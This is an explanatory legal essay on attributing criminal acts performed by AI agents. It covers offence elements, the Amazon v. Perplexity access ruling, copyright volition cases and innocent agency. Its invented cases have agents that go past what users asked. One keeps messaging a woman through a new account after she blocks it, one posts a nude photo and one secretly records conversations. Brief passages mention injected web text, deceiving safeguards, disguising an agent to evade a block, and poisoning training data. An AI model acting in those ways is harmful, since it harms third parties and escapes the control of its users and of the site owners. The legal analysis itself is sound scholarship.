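# When an AI agent performs the act a statute defines, who is the actor

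## What makes an act an offence, and what does an AI agent change?

Criminal law punishes people for acts it forbids. A statute might forbid sending a threat, publishing an intimate picture without consent or recording a private conversation, and its drafters assumed that a person would perform the act. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out through tools such as email, a browser or device settings. It can now do any of these things for a user who typed a single sentence. When it does, the event the statute describes has occurred, but it is not obvious whose act it was.

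The assumption that a human is behind every offence is basic to the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues observe in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the modern legal system "always aims its commands at human beings". It regulates companies and states through the people who act for them, and animals cannot break the law even though they can act.

### The elements of an offence

Lawyers treat an offence as a list of facts, called elements, all of which the prosecution must prove. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute wrote as a model for legislatures, distinguishes conduct (what the person does), attendant circumstances (facts that must be true at the time) and results (what follows). Together these make up the conduct element, or *actus reus*. The mental element, or *mens rea*, is the state of mind that the offence requires. *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (Congressional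 Research Service, 2024) gives the example of a theft law, whose drafters must decide which goods it covers, how much they must be worth, where they must be taken from and how culpable the thief must be.

Billy Counterman's prosecution shows how the list works. Between 2014 and 2016 he sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening a new account each time she blocked him. Colorado charged him with stalking, and the case reached the US Supreme Court as *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023, reproduced on FindLaw). The conduct in the Colorado statute was repeatedly communicating with another person in any form. The communication had to be of a kind that would cause a reasonable person serious emotional distress, which is roughly a circumstance. The result was that the recipient did suffer such distress.

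A jury convicted Counterman, but the Supreme Court set the judgment aside because the state had never had to show that he had any awareness of how threatening his messages were. The Court held that the constitutional protection of speech requires proof of at least recklessness in a prosecution based on threats. Nobody disputed that he had sent the messages, so the only issue was the mental element.

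Section 2.01 of the Code adds a minimum requirement for every offence. A person is guilty only if the liability rests on conduct that includes a voluntary act, or on a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. Reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep or unconsciousness, and conduct under hypnosis are not voluntary, nor is any other movement that is not a product of the actor's own effort or determination. An omission alone is enough only if the offence is defined to include it or another law imposes a duty to act.

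The Code defines an act as a "bodily movement", and software has no body. But the rule only requires conduct to include a voluntary act, so a person who types an instruction and presses enter has met the minimum. It is a separate question whether that typing amounts to the sending, publishing or recording that a statute forbids. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, over an AI agent that shops for its users, has already raised a version of this question in an American court.

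### Four states of mind, and offences that need none

Section 2.02 of the Code defines four mental states. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates them with a drinking glass at a rooftop restaurant. A person acts *purposely* when their conscious object is to do the act or bring about the result. A patron who throws the glass at a rival baseball fan below, hoping to hit him, acts purposely. A person acts *knowingly* towards a result when they are aware that it is practically certain to follow, whether or not they want it. A patron who drops the glass onto a crowd, with no particular wish to hurt anyone but sure that it will land on somebody, acts knowingly.

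*Recklessness* is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The patron puts the glass on the ledge, realises that someone may well knock it off, and leaves it there. It is *negligence* if the patron doesn't realise the danger but a reasonable person would have. Under the Code, both require a gross deviation from the expected standard of conduct or care, so everyday carelessness is not enough.

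The definitions differ slightly when the element is a circumstance, such as the fact that the person in a picture never agreed to its publication. Knowledge then means being aware that the circumstance exists. Purpose also covers someone who believes or hopes that it exists.

Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. If a statute does not specify a mental element, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough. The Code does not normally require that the person knew the act was a crime, so someone who knew all the relevant facts but did not know that a statute covered them usually has no defence.

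The Code is a template that binds nobody until a legislature adopts some version of it. The Congressional Research Service points out that US federal criminal law has no uniform set of mental states, though federal courts sometimes turn to the Code for guidance. The Code's four terms for mental states are still the clearest available.

Some offences require no particular state of mind at all, and others require none for one of their elements. The New York State Senate's *Requirements for criminal liability in general and for offenses of strict liability*, a section of the state's penal law, calls both kinds "strict liability". Typical federal examples involve explosives or toxic substances, which are dangerous enough that people are expected to realise rules probably apply. Under the New York definition, strict liability removes only the state of mind requirement, so somebody must still have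 performed the conduct. If a legislature made recording a conversation a strict liability offence, prosecutors would not have to prove what the defendant knew, but they would still have to prove who made the recording.

### Principal offenders and accessories

Statutes usually name the offender with a word such as "whoever" or "a person". The first section of the United States Code defines both words, as used in Acts of Congress, to include corporations, partnerships and other associations as well as individuals, unless the context indicates otherwise. The *Model Penal Code* has a similar definition. Both definitions use the word "include", which leaves courts some room to read them more broadly, but neither mentions software.

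Several people can be guilty of the same offence in different roles. For England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability*, guidance for prosecutors, defines a principal offender as someone who performs or causes the conduct element with the required state of mind. An accessory helps or encourages the principal offender. If one burglar enters a house and steals while another keeps watch outside, the one who enters is the principal offender and the lookout is an accessory, though a court can punish the lookout just as severely.

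The prosecution often has to prove more about an accessory's state of mind than about the principal offender's. An accessory must intend to help or encourage the crime and must know the facts that make it criminal, even where the principal offender need not. For certain sexual offences against children under 13, the prosecution must prove that an accessory knew the child's age, but not that the principal offender did. The same tends to be true in American law. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that most ordinary offences require the person who commits them to have acted knowingly, whereas aiding and abetting typically requires that the helper wanted the crime to succeed.

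This scheme fits badly when a machine performs the act. The Crown Prosecution Service states that each offence has at least one principal, even if nobody can establish which of the defendants it was. An accessory is someone who helps another to offend. If the software did the act, and software cannot commit an offence, then there is no offender for the user to have helped. The user is therefore either the principal offender or not liable under this scheme. The law has long held people liable for acting through a guiltless human, such as a deceived messenger. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Liability for conduct of another; complicity*, for example, makes a person accountable for conduct that he causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in. That rule may not cover an AI agent, which is not guilty of anything but is also not a person.

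The word "principal" means different things in agency law and criminal law. In agency law, which governs estate agents and company representatives, the principal is the one who gives the instructions. Writers on AI often use the word this way. O'Keefe and colleagues, for example, call developers, deployers and users the "principals" of an AI agent. Being a principal in this sense does not make someone a principal offender in criminal law.

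### The parts of an AI agent

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, divides an agent into components. The central one is a model, usually a large language model, which interprets the task and works out the steps. Standing instructions in ordinary language define the agent's role and limits. The agent may also have a memory that holds information from earlier sessions. Its tools let it write to files, make payments or control devices. Some agents have a computer and browser as their main tool, so they can click and type wherever a person could. The controls are permissions that limit which accounts and data the agent can reach, filters that check for unsafe instructions, and points at which a human has to approve the next step. A log records what the agent did.

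These parts work in a loop. The model receives the user's request, the standing instructions and anything relevant from memory. It produces a request to use a tool, for instance to send a given text to a given address. If the permissions allow it, the surrounding software carries out that request and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. The loop runs until the task is finished or something stops it.

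No single person controls all of this. The developer builds the model or the agent and shapes its default behaviour. A deployer, the business or person that runs the agent or offers it to users, typically writes the standing instructions, selects the tools and decides when the agent must ask for approval. The user supplies the goal and gives the agent access to accounts and devices. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes the agent as operating within nested instructions from two or more actors. The supply chain can be longer, with separate firms providing the platform and the tools, or shorter, since one company may both develop and deploy the agent. Outsiders can also influence the agent by planting text that it reads and mistakes for an instruction.

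Older software also sends messages and switches on cameras while its owner is asleep, and nobody thought this posed a problem for criminal law. A scheduled email goes to the address the user entered, with the words the user wrote, at the time the user picked. A motion-activated camera follows one rule that somebody set. In both cases, every fact that might matter under a statute traces back to a human choice.

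An agent, by contrast, can start from a goal. In Krook's example, it finds the best train from Paris to London and also books the ticket. If the goal is to win back a customer, the agent may decide whom to write to, through which channel, in what tone, and what to do if no answer comes. Although the user chose the goal, the agent has chosen most of the facts that would appear in a criminal charge. A model can also misread what the user wants and build a plan that contradicts it.

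How much an AI agent decides for itself is a matter of degree. IMDA notes that most business systems mix fixed rules with some freedom, and that an agent following a detailed procedure has far less to decide than one told to use its own judgment. Human involvement also varies, from a person approving every action to a person at most reviewing the record afterwards. IMDA suggests requiring approval before irreversible steps, including sending communications. Under that arrangement a person approves each message, but when an agent runs unattended, the original request may be the only human decision.

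The log can then become the main evidence of what happened in between. It is better evidence of the steps than of the reasons for them because, as IMDA warns, a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

### Three cases and four candidates

Three invented cases show where the difficulty lies.

A man's former partner emails him that she wants no further contact. His AI agent can read the mailbox containing her email. He tells the agent to get her to agree to meet him. Over four days the agent sends her eleven messages, and when she blocks his address, it opens a new account and continues. He sees none of the messages before they are sent.

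A woman gives her agent access to her photo library and asks it to make a public online album about a past relationship. The agent selects forty pictures and posts them. One shows her former boyfriend naked. He sent it to her privately and never agreed that anyone else could see it.

A householder asks the agent that controls the devices at home to keep track of what happens there during working hours. The householder doesn't mention sound, but the agent turns on the microphone of a living-room camera, sets it to record whenever someone speaks, and saves the files to the householder's account. A cleaner and two visiting friends talk in that room during the week, and nobody has told them about the recording.

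In each case, the actor could be the user, the deployer, the developer or the agent. The user set the goal and gave the agent access to the mailbox, the photo library or the camera, but did not choose the step that makes the case look like a crime. The deployer ran the service and decided whether the agent would stop and ask first. The developer built the system that made the choices, but had never heard of the people they affected. The agent opened the second account, selected the picture or switched on the microphone. No prosecutor can charge the agent, because current law, as Krook puts it, treats an AI system as software or property, with neither the legal capacity to act nor a mind that could be guilty.

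## Whose act is it when software carries out a user's instruction?

Courts had rarely addressed this question before August 2026, when the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled on an appeal in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. Perplexity is an AI startup whose web browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop for the user. Amazon objected to the agent shopping in its store and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking. The Act is primarily a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. Courts interpret its words the same way in criminal and civil cases, so this civil case produced a ruling on who performs the conduct element of a crime.

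The conduct in question is accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond what is authorised, and obtaining information as a result. Neither company denied that somebody had accessed Amazon's computers, but they disagreed about who had done so.

### How the assistant shops

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own machine, as Google Chrome does. In the court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) described what happens when a user tells Comet's agent, the Assistant, to find an item on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser then requests the next page from Amazon. Perplexity's servers and Amazon's servers never communicate directly.

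Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store, and repeated this afterwards. Browsers usually identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed when the Assistant was active and made it easy to block. Amazon still identified and blocked the Assistant for a time. The companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string, and the Ninth Circuit left that dispute unresolved in a footnote.

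Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. In March 2026 a district judge, Maxine Chesney, indicated that the case was close but granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a lawsuit continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Her order relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that this decision lets a platform revoke an outside company's access even if users willingly shared their login details with that company. If the company continues to access the platform after a cease-and-desist letter, its access is unauthorised.

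The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction before it took effect and heard the appeal in June. According to a report on the investor site Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He said much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

### "A tool, not a person"

On 4 August the three judges lifted the injunction. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and Smith read that word to mean persons. The Assistant, he wrote, is "a tool, not a person", no matter how sophisticated it has become. He cited a dictionary and a statutory definition that lists individuals and various kinds of business. That definition comes from the federal firearms chapter, but the general definition in the first section of the United States Code has a very similar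 list. Some scholars propose changing the law so that an agent could be the actor. Under the existing text, the court saw only two possible actors, the user and Perplexity.

It therefore asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to access Amazon. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or part of one. In Smith's view, the user accessed Amazon's servers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and may have sent instructions, but Smith did not think those activities alone amounted to entering the servers.

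Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details without making Apple the shopper. Perplexity argued that any intention the Assistant seemed to have belonged to the user, because software has none of its own. Amazon replied that Safari passively displays pages, whereas Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". Amazon argued that the Assistant's autonomous actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed them. Smith did not expressly adopt the Safari comparison. He accepted that the Assistant appeared to do more than passively collect data, but still attributed the access to the user.

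He also had to deal with *Power Ventures*. Power ran a service that displayed a user's contacts from several social networks on one page. As part of a promotion, it caused messages to be sent to its users' friends within Facebook, and it carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable. Smith distinguished the case mainly because the earlier judges had assumed, without discussing it, that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and had focused on whether that access was authorised. This distinction is rather thin, since a court that holds a company liable for unauthorised access has necessarily treated the company as the one that gained access. A better distinction, though Smith did not rely on it, is that Power was running its own marketing campaign, while the Assistant was buying what the customer wanted.

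The rule of lenity, under which courts resolve genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, supported the same result. Smith warned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for conspiracy or for aiding and abetting Perplexity's access. He thought Congress probably had not meant to expose people to that liability for using an agent to shop.

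The ruling was intended partly to protect users, yet it attributes the conduct to them. That did not harm Amazon's customers, who were entitled to enter their own accounts. But if a user told an agent to enter someone else's account without the right to do so, the same reasoning would make the user the person who gained access. In a comment on McCarthy's (2026) blog post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. The court noted only that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

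Amazon's second claim was under a California statute that covers a person who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or *causes* it to be accessed. This wording looks like a much better fit, because Perplexity's servers send the instructions that the Assistant follows. Smith wrote in a single paragraph that even if the California definition is broader, the focus is still on the person accessing or causing the access, and that person was the user.

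He did not explain why Perplexity's instructions were not a cause, or why an event could not have two causes. This is the weakest part of the opinion, and the omission matters outside hacking law too. For example, the Crown Prosecution Service's definition of a principal offender includes anyone who performs or causes the conduct element.

The court limited its holding to the word "access", as applied to this assistant on Amazon's site and on the evidence then before the court. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, and whether on other facts Perplexity might control the Assistant in such a way that Perplexity itself gained entry. Because the ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win these claims.

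### The case after August

On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger group of the court's judges (Yona, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*, 2026). Amazon argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents entering secure systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). It also argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review, and that the panel's decision might "occupy the field" because there was so little other case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court denied the request on 10 September and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

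On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the ongoing lawsuit, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The August ruling depends so heavily on the evidence before the court that new technical evidence could matter more than a new legal argument.

Amazon had also just begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin observes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. A contract claim doesn't require showing that the AI company entered anything, and the notice relies on the customer's promise.

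### Who makes the copy?

Copyright courts have dealt with an older version of this problem since the 1990s. A person can infringe copyright without meaning to, so courts don't have to determine the defendant's state of mind, which matters so much in criminal law. They do have to decide whether the company or its customer made the copy. To do this, they required volitional conduct, meaning a deliberate act by the defendant that is tied closely enough to what the machine then did to count as its cause.

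The requirement began with *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). A former Scientology minister had posted church texts to an online discussion group through a small bulletin board, which connected to the internet through the provider Netcom. Netcom's computers automatically copied and forwarded whatever they received. A federal court in California held that even strict liability requires "some element of volition or causation", and that this was missing when someone else used the system to make a copy. The judge compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier that the public can use.

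The church had complained to Netcom about the posts, and the judge left open whether Netcom was liable for contributing to the minister's infringement by failing to act. Under this ruling, running a machine is not the same as doing each thing the machine does, but a company may still be liable for helping with a specific wrong it knows about.

*Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually known as the *Cablevision* case, applied this to equipment that the company ran itself. Cablevision, a cable company, planned a video recorder that would store recordings on the company's servers instead of in the customer's home. Customers would choose a programme from an on-screen guide or press a record button while watching. A federal appeals court in New York held that the customer, not Cablevision, made the copy. The court distinguished asking a human employee to copy something from giving an order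 to a system that "automatically obeys commands".

An AI agent fits neither the example of the employee nor that of the recorder exactly. It is not a person, so it has no volition that the law recognises, but it does more than carry out a specific command. Cablevision's customer named the programme to be recorded, whereas the woman who asked her agent for an album about a past relationship did not specify any of the pictures.

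The Supreme Court took a different approach in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo kept thousands of tiny antennas in a warehouse and used them to stream broadcast television. When a subscriber picked a programme, the system assigned an antenna to that person, made an individual copy and sent it over the internet. Aereo therefore argued that only the subscriber "performed" the programme, in the language of copyright law. Six justices held that Aereo performed it too, largely because its service closely resembled the cable television systems that Congress had changed the law in 1976 to cover.

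Three dissenting justices would have applied the volitional-conduct test and treated the subscriber's choice of programme as decisive. The majority neither adopted nor rejected that test, and lower courts have continued to use it. Under *Aereo*, however, a user's click does not always protect the company that runs the machine. The majority also noted that under the 1976 law both a broadcaster and a viewer "perform" a television programme, so one event can have two actors. The Ninth Circuit treated access to Amazon as the act of either the user or Perplexity and did not consider whether it might be both.

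In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), a copyright dispute over property photographs, the Ninth Circuit said a company is a direct infringer only if it exercised control beyond the general running of its website, selected the material, or instigated the copying. If that test were applied to Comet, the user instigates the purchase, but Perplexity's servers select many of the steps. The test could well be less favorable to Perplexity than the August ruling was.

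These cases are civil and concern only copyright. If a company is not the direct infringer, a copyright owner can often still sue it for contributing to someone else's infringement. Criminal law lacks an equally easy alternative, because a prosecutor who cannot show that the company was the principal offender normally has to prove that it meant to help with the crime.

### Changing one fact at a time

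Many agents already run on the company's servers instead of in the user's browser. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on "its own virtual computer" (Wu 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*). If such an agent used Amazon, the company's machines would contact Amazon directly, and the technical fact that helped Perplexity most would be absent. If a court decided that the company had gained access, *Power Ventures* would fully apply, and the customer's permission would not be enough once Amazon had objected.

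*Cablevision* supports the opposite conclusion, because the court held that the customer made the copy even though the company's servers did all the copying. Smith's worry about turning ordinary shoppers into criminals would also remain. The company would face a greater risk of liability than Perplexity did, but the result is far from certain.

Suppose the agent runs locally but acts on a schedule, reordering coffee every Monday while the user is asleep. The delay should make little difference. *Cablevision*'s customers could choose a programme in advance, and the machine recorded it when it aired, whether or not anyone was watching. The instruction to reorder is still a voluntary act, even though it comes well before the purchase.

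A standing instruction is a weaker basis for attributing an act to the user when the agent has more to decide each time. "Keep the kitchen stocked" leaves the agent much more to decide than "buy this coffee every Monday," which settles nearly everything in advance. As Smith describes it, the Assistant could not operate wholly independently and relied on the user's direction. A court could distinguish the Assistant from an agent that has been running for months on one vague instruction.

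Finally, suppose the developer builds the agent to get past one shop's block. The connection still runs through the user's browser, so on Smith's reasoning the user still enters. But the developer has deliberately chosen to bypass a specific site's refusal of its product, and the user may know nothing about it. Goldman, in his comments on McCarthy's post, reads the opinion as inviting courts to examine what providers do to help their users. On his reading, a provider that crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line" becomes the relevant actor.

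Goldman recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, which are rather unclear, the brokers operated the software, while RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG itself.

Wu thinks the alleged disguise makes no difference in Perplexity's case. Amazon aimed its block at the software, and the customer's login remained valid, so on this view the disguise only let a customer who was entitled to enter keep using a preferred tool. That is a good argument about whether the access was authorised, but it is less convincing about who acted, because a developer that designs a way around a known block has done more than supply a general-purpose browser. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the developer has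 done enough to "access" the site.

### Does it matter where the program runs?

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) attributes the August ruling partly to the fact that Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. Wu objects that this way of identifying the actor cannot last, because agents are moving from users' computers to providers' servers. A customer who orders the same kettle through two agents may not know that one runs on a laptop and the other in a data centre. Yet where the agent runs could determine whether the provider has potentially committed a federal crime.

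Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, suggests that such a rule gives developers a powerful incentive to build agents that work through users' browsers and devices. That may be harmless for shopping, but it would be odd for responsibility for a threat or a stolen file to depend on that design choice.

One reply is that the statute itself makes the technology relevant. If access means entering a computer, a court has to ask who entered, and the route of the connection is evidence of that. The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, praises the ruling as a "commonsense technical interpretation" of the Act. Offences defined by other verbs, such as sending threats or publishing intimate images, are not about entering a computer, so the ruling does not require courts to look at network connections in those cases.

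This reply limits the problem to hacking law but does not solve it. Hackers routinely attack through other people's computers, and nobody doubts that the hacker has accessed the final target, even though the hacker's own machine never communicates with it directly. Access therefore cannot require direct contact. Perplexity differs from a hacker because the owner of the computer in the middle asked for the purchase and was entitled to make it.

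Wu would have courts ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, courts should presume that the provider shares the user's permission, wherever the software runs. That presumption would fail if the provider used the session for its own purposes, such as a commercial project the user never requested. Wu bases this test on agency law, under which a representative's authority extends only to the assigned task and whatever is necessary or incidental to it.

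There is some precedent for this. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a support company used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for customers with Oracle licences, although Oracle's terms banned the method. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate the California statute, because the taking itself was generally permitted. One objection is that a website cannot see what the user asked for, so it may struggle to show that an agent went beyond the user's instructions. Wu answers that the website's owner can examine the agent's requests on its own servers and obtain the remaining evidence through a lawsuit.

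For shopping, the errand test works better than one based on network architecture, but it was designed for disputes between a user's purposes and a company's. In the case of the householder whose agent switched on a microphone unprompted, Wu's presumption would attribute that step to the householder, because the company that supplied the agent gained nothing from it. Under the agency law behind the presumption, attribution would depend on whether recording the cleaner's conversation was necessary or incidental to the task. If it was neither, the agent was not on an errand for either the householder or the company.

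## Is an AI agent an "innocent agent"?

An innocent agent is a guiltless human through whom someone else commits an offence. That other person is the principal offender, even though the innocent agent did what the statute describes. Whether an AI agent can be an innocent agent depends on how courts and legislatures have defined the doctrine.

### The cases behind the doctrine

The usual starting point is *R v Michael*, an English murder case from 1840. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and told her to give it to the baby as medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and put the bottle away. The nurse's five-year-old son later found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although the nurse had not followed her instruction and the boy had never received one. *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide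 to Australia's federal criminal code from the Attorney-General's Department, explains that the law treats the boy's act as the mother's own.

Alldridge (1990) explains in *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* that in the early cases, the person the defendant acted through was innocent because of ignorance or youth. Later courts held that a defendant can also act through someone the law excuses because of insanity. The Attorney-General's Department cites *Matusevich v The Queen*, a 1977 Australian decision, for this rule.

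The doctrine also applies to office work. In *R v Butt* (1884), a man gave his employer's bookkeeper false information, which the bookkeeper entered in the accounts in good faith. The man was guilty of falsifying the accounts as a principal offender. A user who gives an AI agent false invoices and tells it to update the books does much the same thing.

*R v Cogan and Leak* (1976) is the most disputed case. Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife, and led him to believe that she consented when she did not. Cogan escaped liability because of his mistaken belief, but the English Court of Appeal held that Leak was still guilty of aiding and abetting rape. It added that prosecutors could have charged Leak as the principal offender, acting through Cogan. This was bold because English law at the time did not recognise that a husband could rape his wife by his own act.

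### What the prosecution must prove

Many legislatures have since codified the doctrine, and their wording matters when the intermediary is a machine. Section 2.06(2)(a) of the *Model Penal Code*, like the Pennsylvania statute, covers a defendant who causes an "innocent or irresponsible" person to engage in the conduct, provided the defendant has the state of mind the offence requires. Section 25(1) of the German Criminal Code punishes whoever commits an offence "themselves or through another". Lawyers call the second form indirect perpetration. In US federal law, section 2(b) of Title 18 applies to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if that person or someone else performed it directly.

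Australia's federal code sets out the requirements most clearly. The prosecution must prove that the defendant had the required state of mind for every element of the offence, that the defendant procured another person's conduct, and that this conduct would have been an offence if the defendant had engaged in it personally.

To procure conduct is to bring it about intentionally. In an example from the Attorney-General's Department, a passenger who openly plies a driver with alcohol helps the driver to commit a drink-driving offence, but a passenger who secretly spikes the driver's drink procures it. Two people's conduct can also make up one offence, as when a fraudster carries out the deception by posting a false order and sends an unwitting helper to collect the goods.

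None of this requires a guilty intermediary. Alldridge traces the reason to an old English rule that nobody could be an accessory unless there was a guilty principal offender. Originally the principal had to be convicted first, and that requirement did not disappear completely until 1826. In the founding cases, judges therefore had to treat the person behind the scheme as the principal offender or let that person go. Under the Australian code, prosecutors don't have to prove that the intermediary was innocent, which helps when nobody can establish what the intermediary knew.

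### Calling off a carrier, and other interruptions

Student Law Notes' *White v Ridley (1978) 140 CLR 342* summarises an Australian case in which a man tried and failed to stop an airline from bringing his drugs into the country. The Attorney-General's Department cites the case for the rule that the importing offence is complete when an unwitting carrier enters Australia with the drug. Under that rule, an attempt to call off the carrier prevents the offence only if it succeeds.

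Suppose the man whose agent is writing to his former partner tells it to stop after the third message, but a fault keeps it running. He is in much the same position as the importer, because he started a process and failed to stop it. But an AI agent is usually easier to stop than an aeroplane, so a court might be less forgiving of a user who sent one message saying "stop" and didn't check whether it had worked. Whether he still has the state of mind the offence requires is a separate question.

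Someone other than the innocent agent may also carry out part of the act. In the High Court of Australia case *Pinkstone v The Queen* (2004), Anthony Pinkstone had handed two boxes to the airline Ansett in Sydney for transport to Perth. One contained 725 grams of methylamphetamine, hidden in a safe. In Perth, police officers dressed as Ansett staff gave that box to the man who came to collect it. Pinkstone accepted that the airline was his innocent agent, but argued that the police were not, because they knew what was happening and had made the delivery themselves. On his account, he had only attempted to supply the drug.

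Two of the judges, Gleeson and Heydon, thought this would have been a good point if the prosecution had needed to prove delivery and the police had taken exclusive control of the box. In that case, they would not have attributed the officers' conduct to Pinkstone, because the officers "were acting independently of him". But the statute defined supplying to include sending, and Pinkstone had sent the drug by the time Ansett unloaded it in Perth. The High Court dismissed his appeal.

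With AI agents, the nearest equivalent is an outsider who plants text on a web page that causes someone else's agent to send a threat. Like the police, the outsider knows what is happening and acts independently of the user, so the outsider is the obvious candidate for principal offender. If the agent makes an odd choice without outside interference, there is no other person the law could attribute that choice to.

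### Instrument or intermediary?

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed three widely debated models of criminal liability for AI. Under the first, perpetration via another, the AI system is an innocent agent and the programmer or user is the offender. The second, natural probable consequence, covers a person who plans to use an AI system for one crime when the system then commits a different one. The third would make the AI system itself liable, which would require the law to accept software as an offender.

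Supporters of the first model compare a robot to a child or a mentally ill person because it has no guilt of its own and the user exploits its ignorance of the legal context. Kızılırmak (2025), in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the comparison. An innocent agent performs the forbidden act without the guilty mind, so calling a machine an innocent agent means accepting that machines can act. He objects that Hallevy's examples would imply that even a screwdriver acts. He argues that a surgeon who operates with an AI-driven machine is the sole perpetrator, because "another" in the German code means another human being.

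Kızılırmak also argues that indirect perpetration depends on dominating someone's will, through superior knowledge or stronger willpower, and that software has no will to dominate. One might reply that getting past a model's safeguards with a false story is very similar to deceiving a messenger. He accepts that people can manipulate AI systems but does not regard this as control over a will.

Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, reaches the same conclusion about war crimes. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers crimes committed "through another person", whether or not that person is criminally responsible. This does not fit an autonomous weapon, because an AI system is not a person. He writes that it is not used "like an instrument", because "it *is* an instrument". He imagines a specialist who corrupts the training data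 of an enemy's targeting system so that it strikes civilians. Coco considers this similar to pulling a trigger, so he regards the specialist as a direct perpetrator.

The wording of most codes supports the instrument view. The *Model Penal Code* and the Australian code both require another "person", and software is not one. Section 2(b), however, requires an act that somebody caused "to be done", without specifying who or what must do it. Kızılırmak treats it as equivalent to the German provision, but a prosecutor could argue that it covers a machine. A defendant might answer that only people perform "acts". But the test under the section is whether the act would be an offence if a person had performed it directly, and that test can be applied even if a machine did the work.

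Coco thinks the choice between the two views matters little, because the human is a perpetrator either way. That is true when an AI system does exactly what a user with criminal intent planned, but not for every offence or every agent.

### Offences that a person must commit personally

Alldridge distinguishes offences defined by a result, such as murder, from those defined by conduct. Someone who releases a poisonous snake near an enemy, intending to kill him, is guilty of murder if its bite kills him. Because murder doesn't require the killer to inflict the fatal injury himself, there is no need for a doctrine of innocent agency. The same is true of a trap, a timer or an AI agent that someone uses to cause a death.

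The innocent agent doctrine is harder to apply when the statute describes what the offender must do. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor gave careless directions to a driver, who followed them without being at fault. The conductor had not driven the bus himself, and he was not guilty of aiding careless driving because the driver had not committed that offence. In *Pratt v Martin* (1911), a man sent his dog onto someone else's land. The game law required the offender to enter the land himself, and the court held that the man had not done so.

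Alldridge applied this reasoning to burglary in 1990. He imagined an adult who sends a child, a trained monkey or a robot into a building, and doubted that the adult "enters" in any of these cases. If he is right, treating an AI-controlled robot as an instrument doesn't make its user a burglar. The court would still have to decide whether a person can enter a building by means of an instrument, and English lawyers were unsure about that.

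Legislation on innocent agency could avoid the problem. In 1989 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published a draft code that would have made a person guilty through an innocent agent even if the offence implied personal performance. But the draft required the agent to be another person, and Alldridge complained that this left out animals. So it would not have covered robots, even though its rule would be the most useful one against a robot's user.

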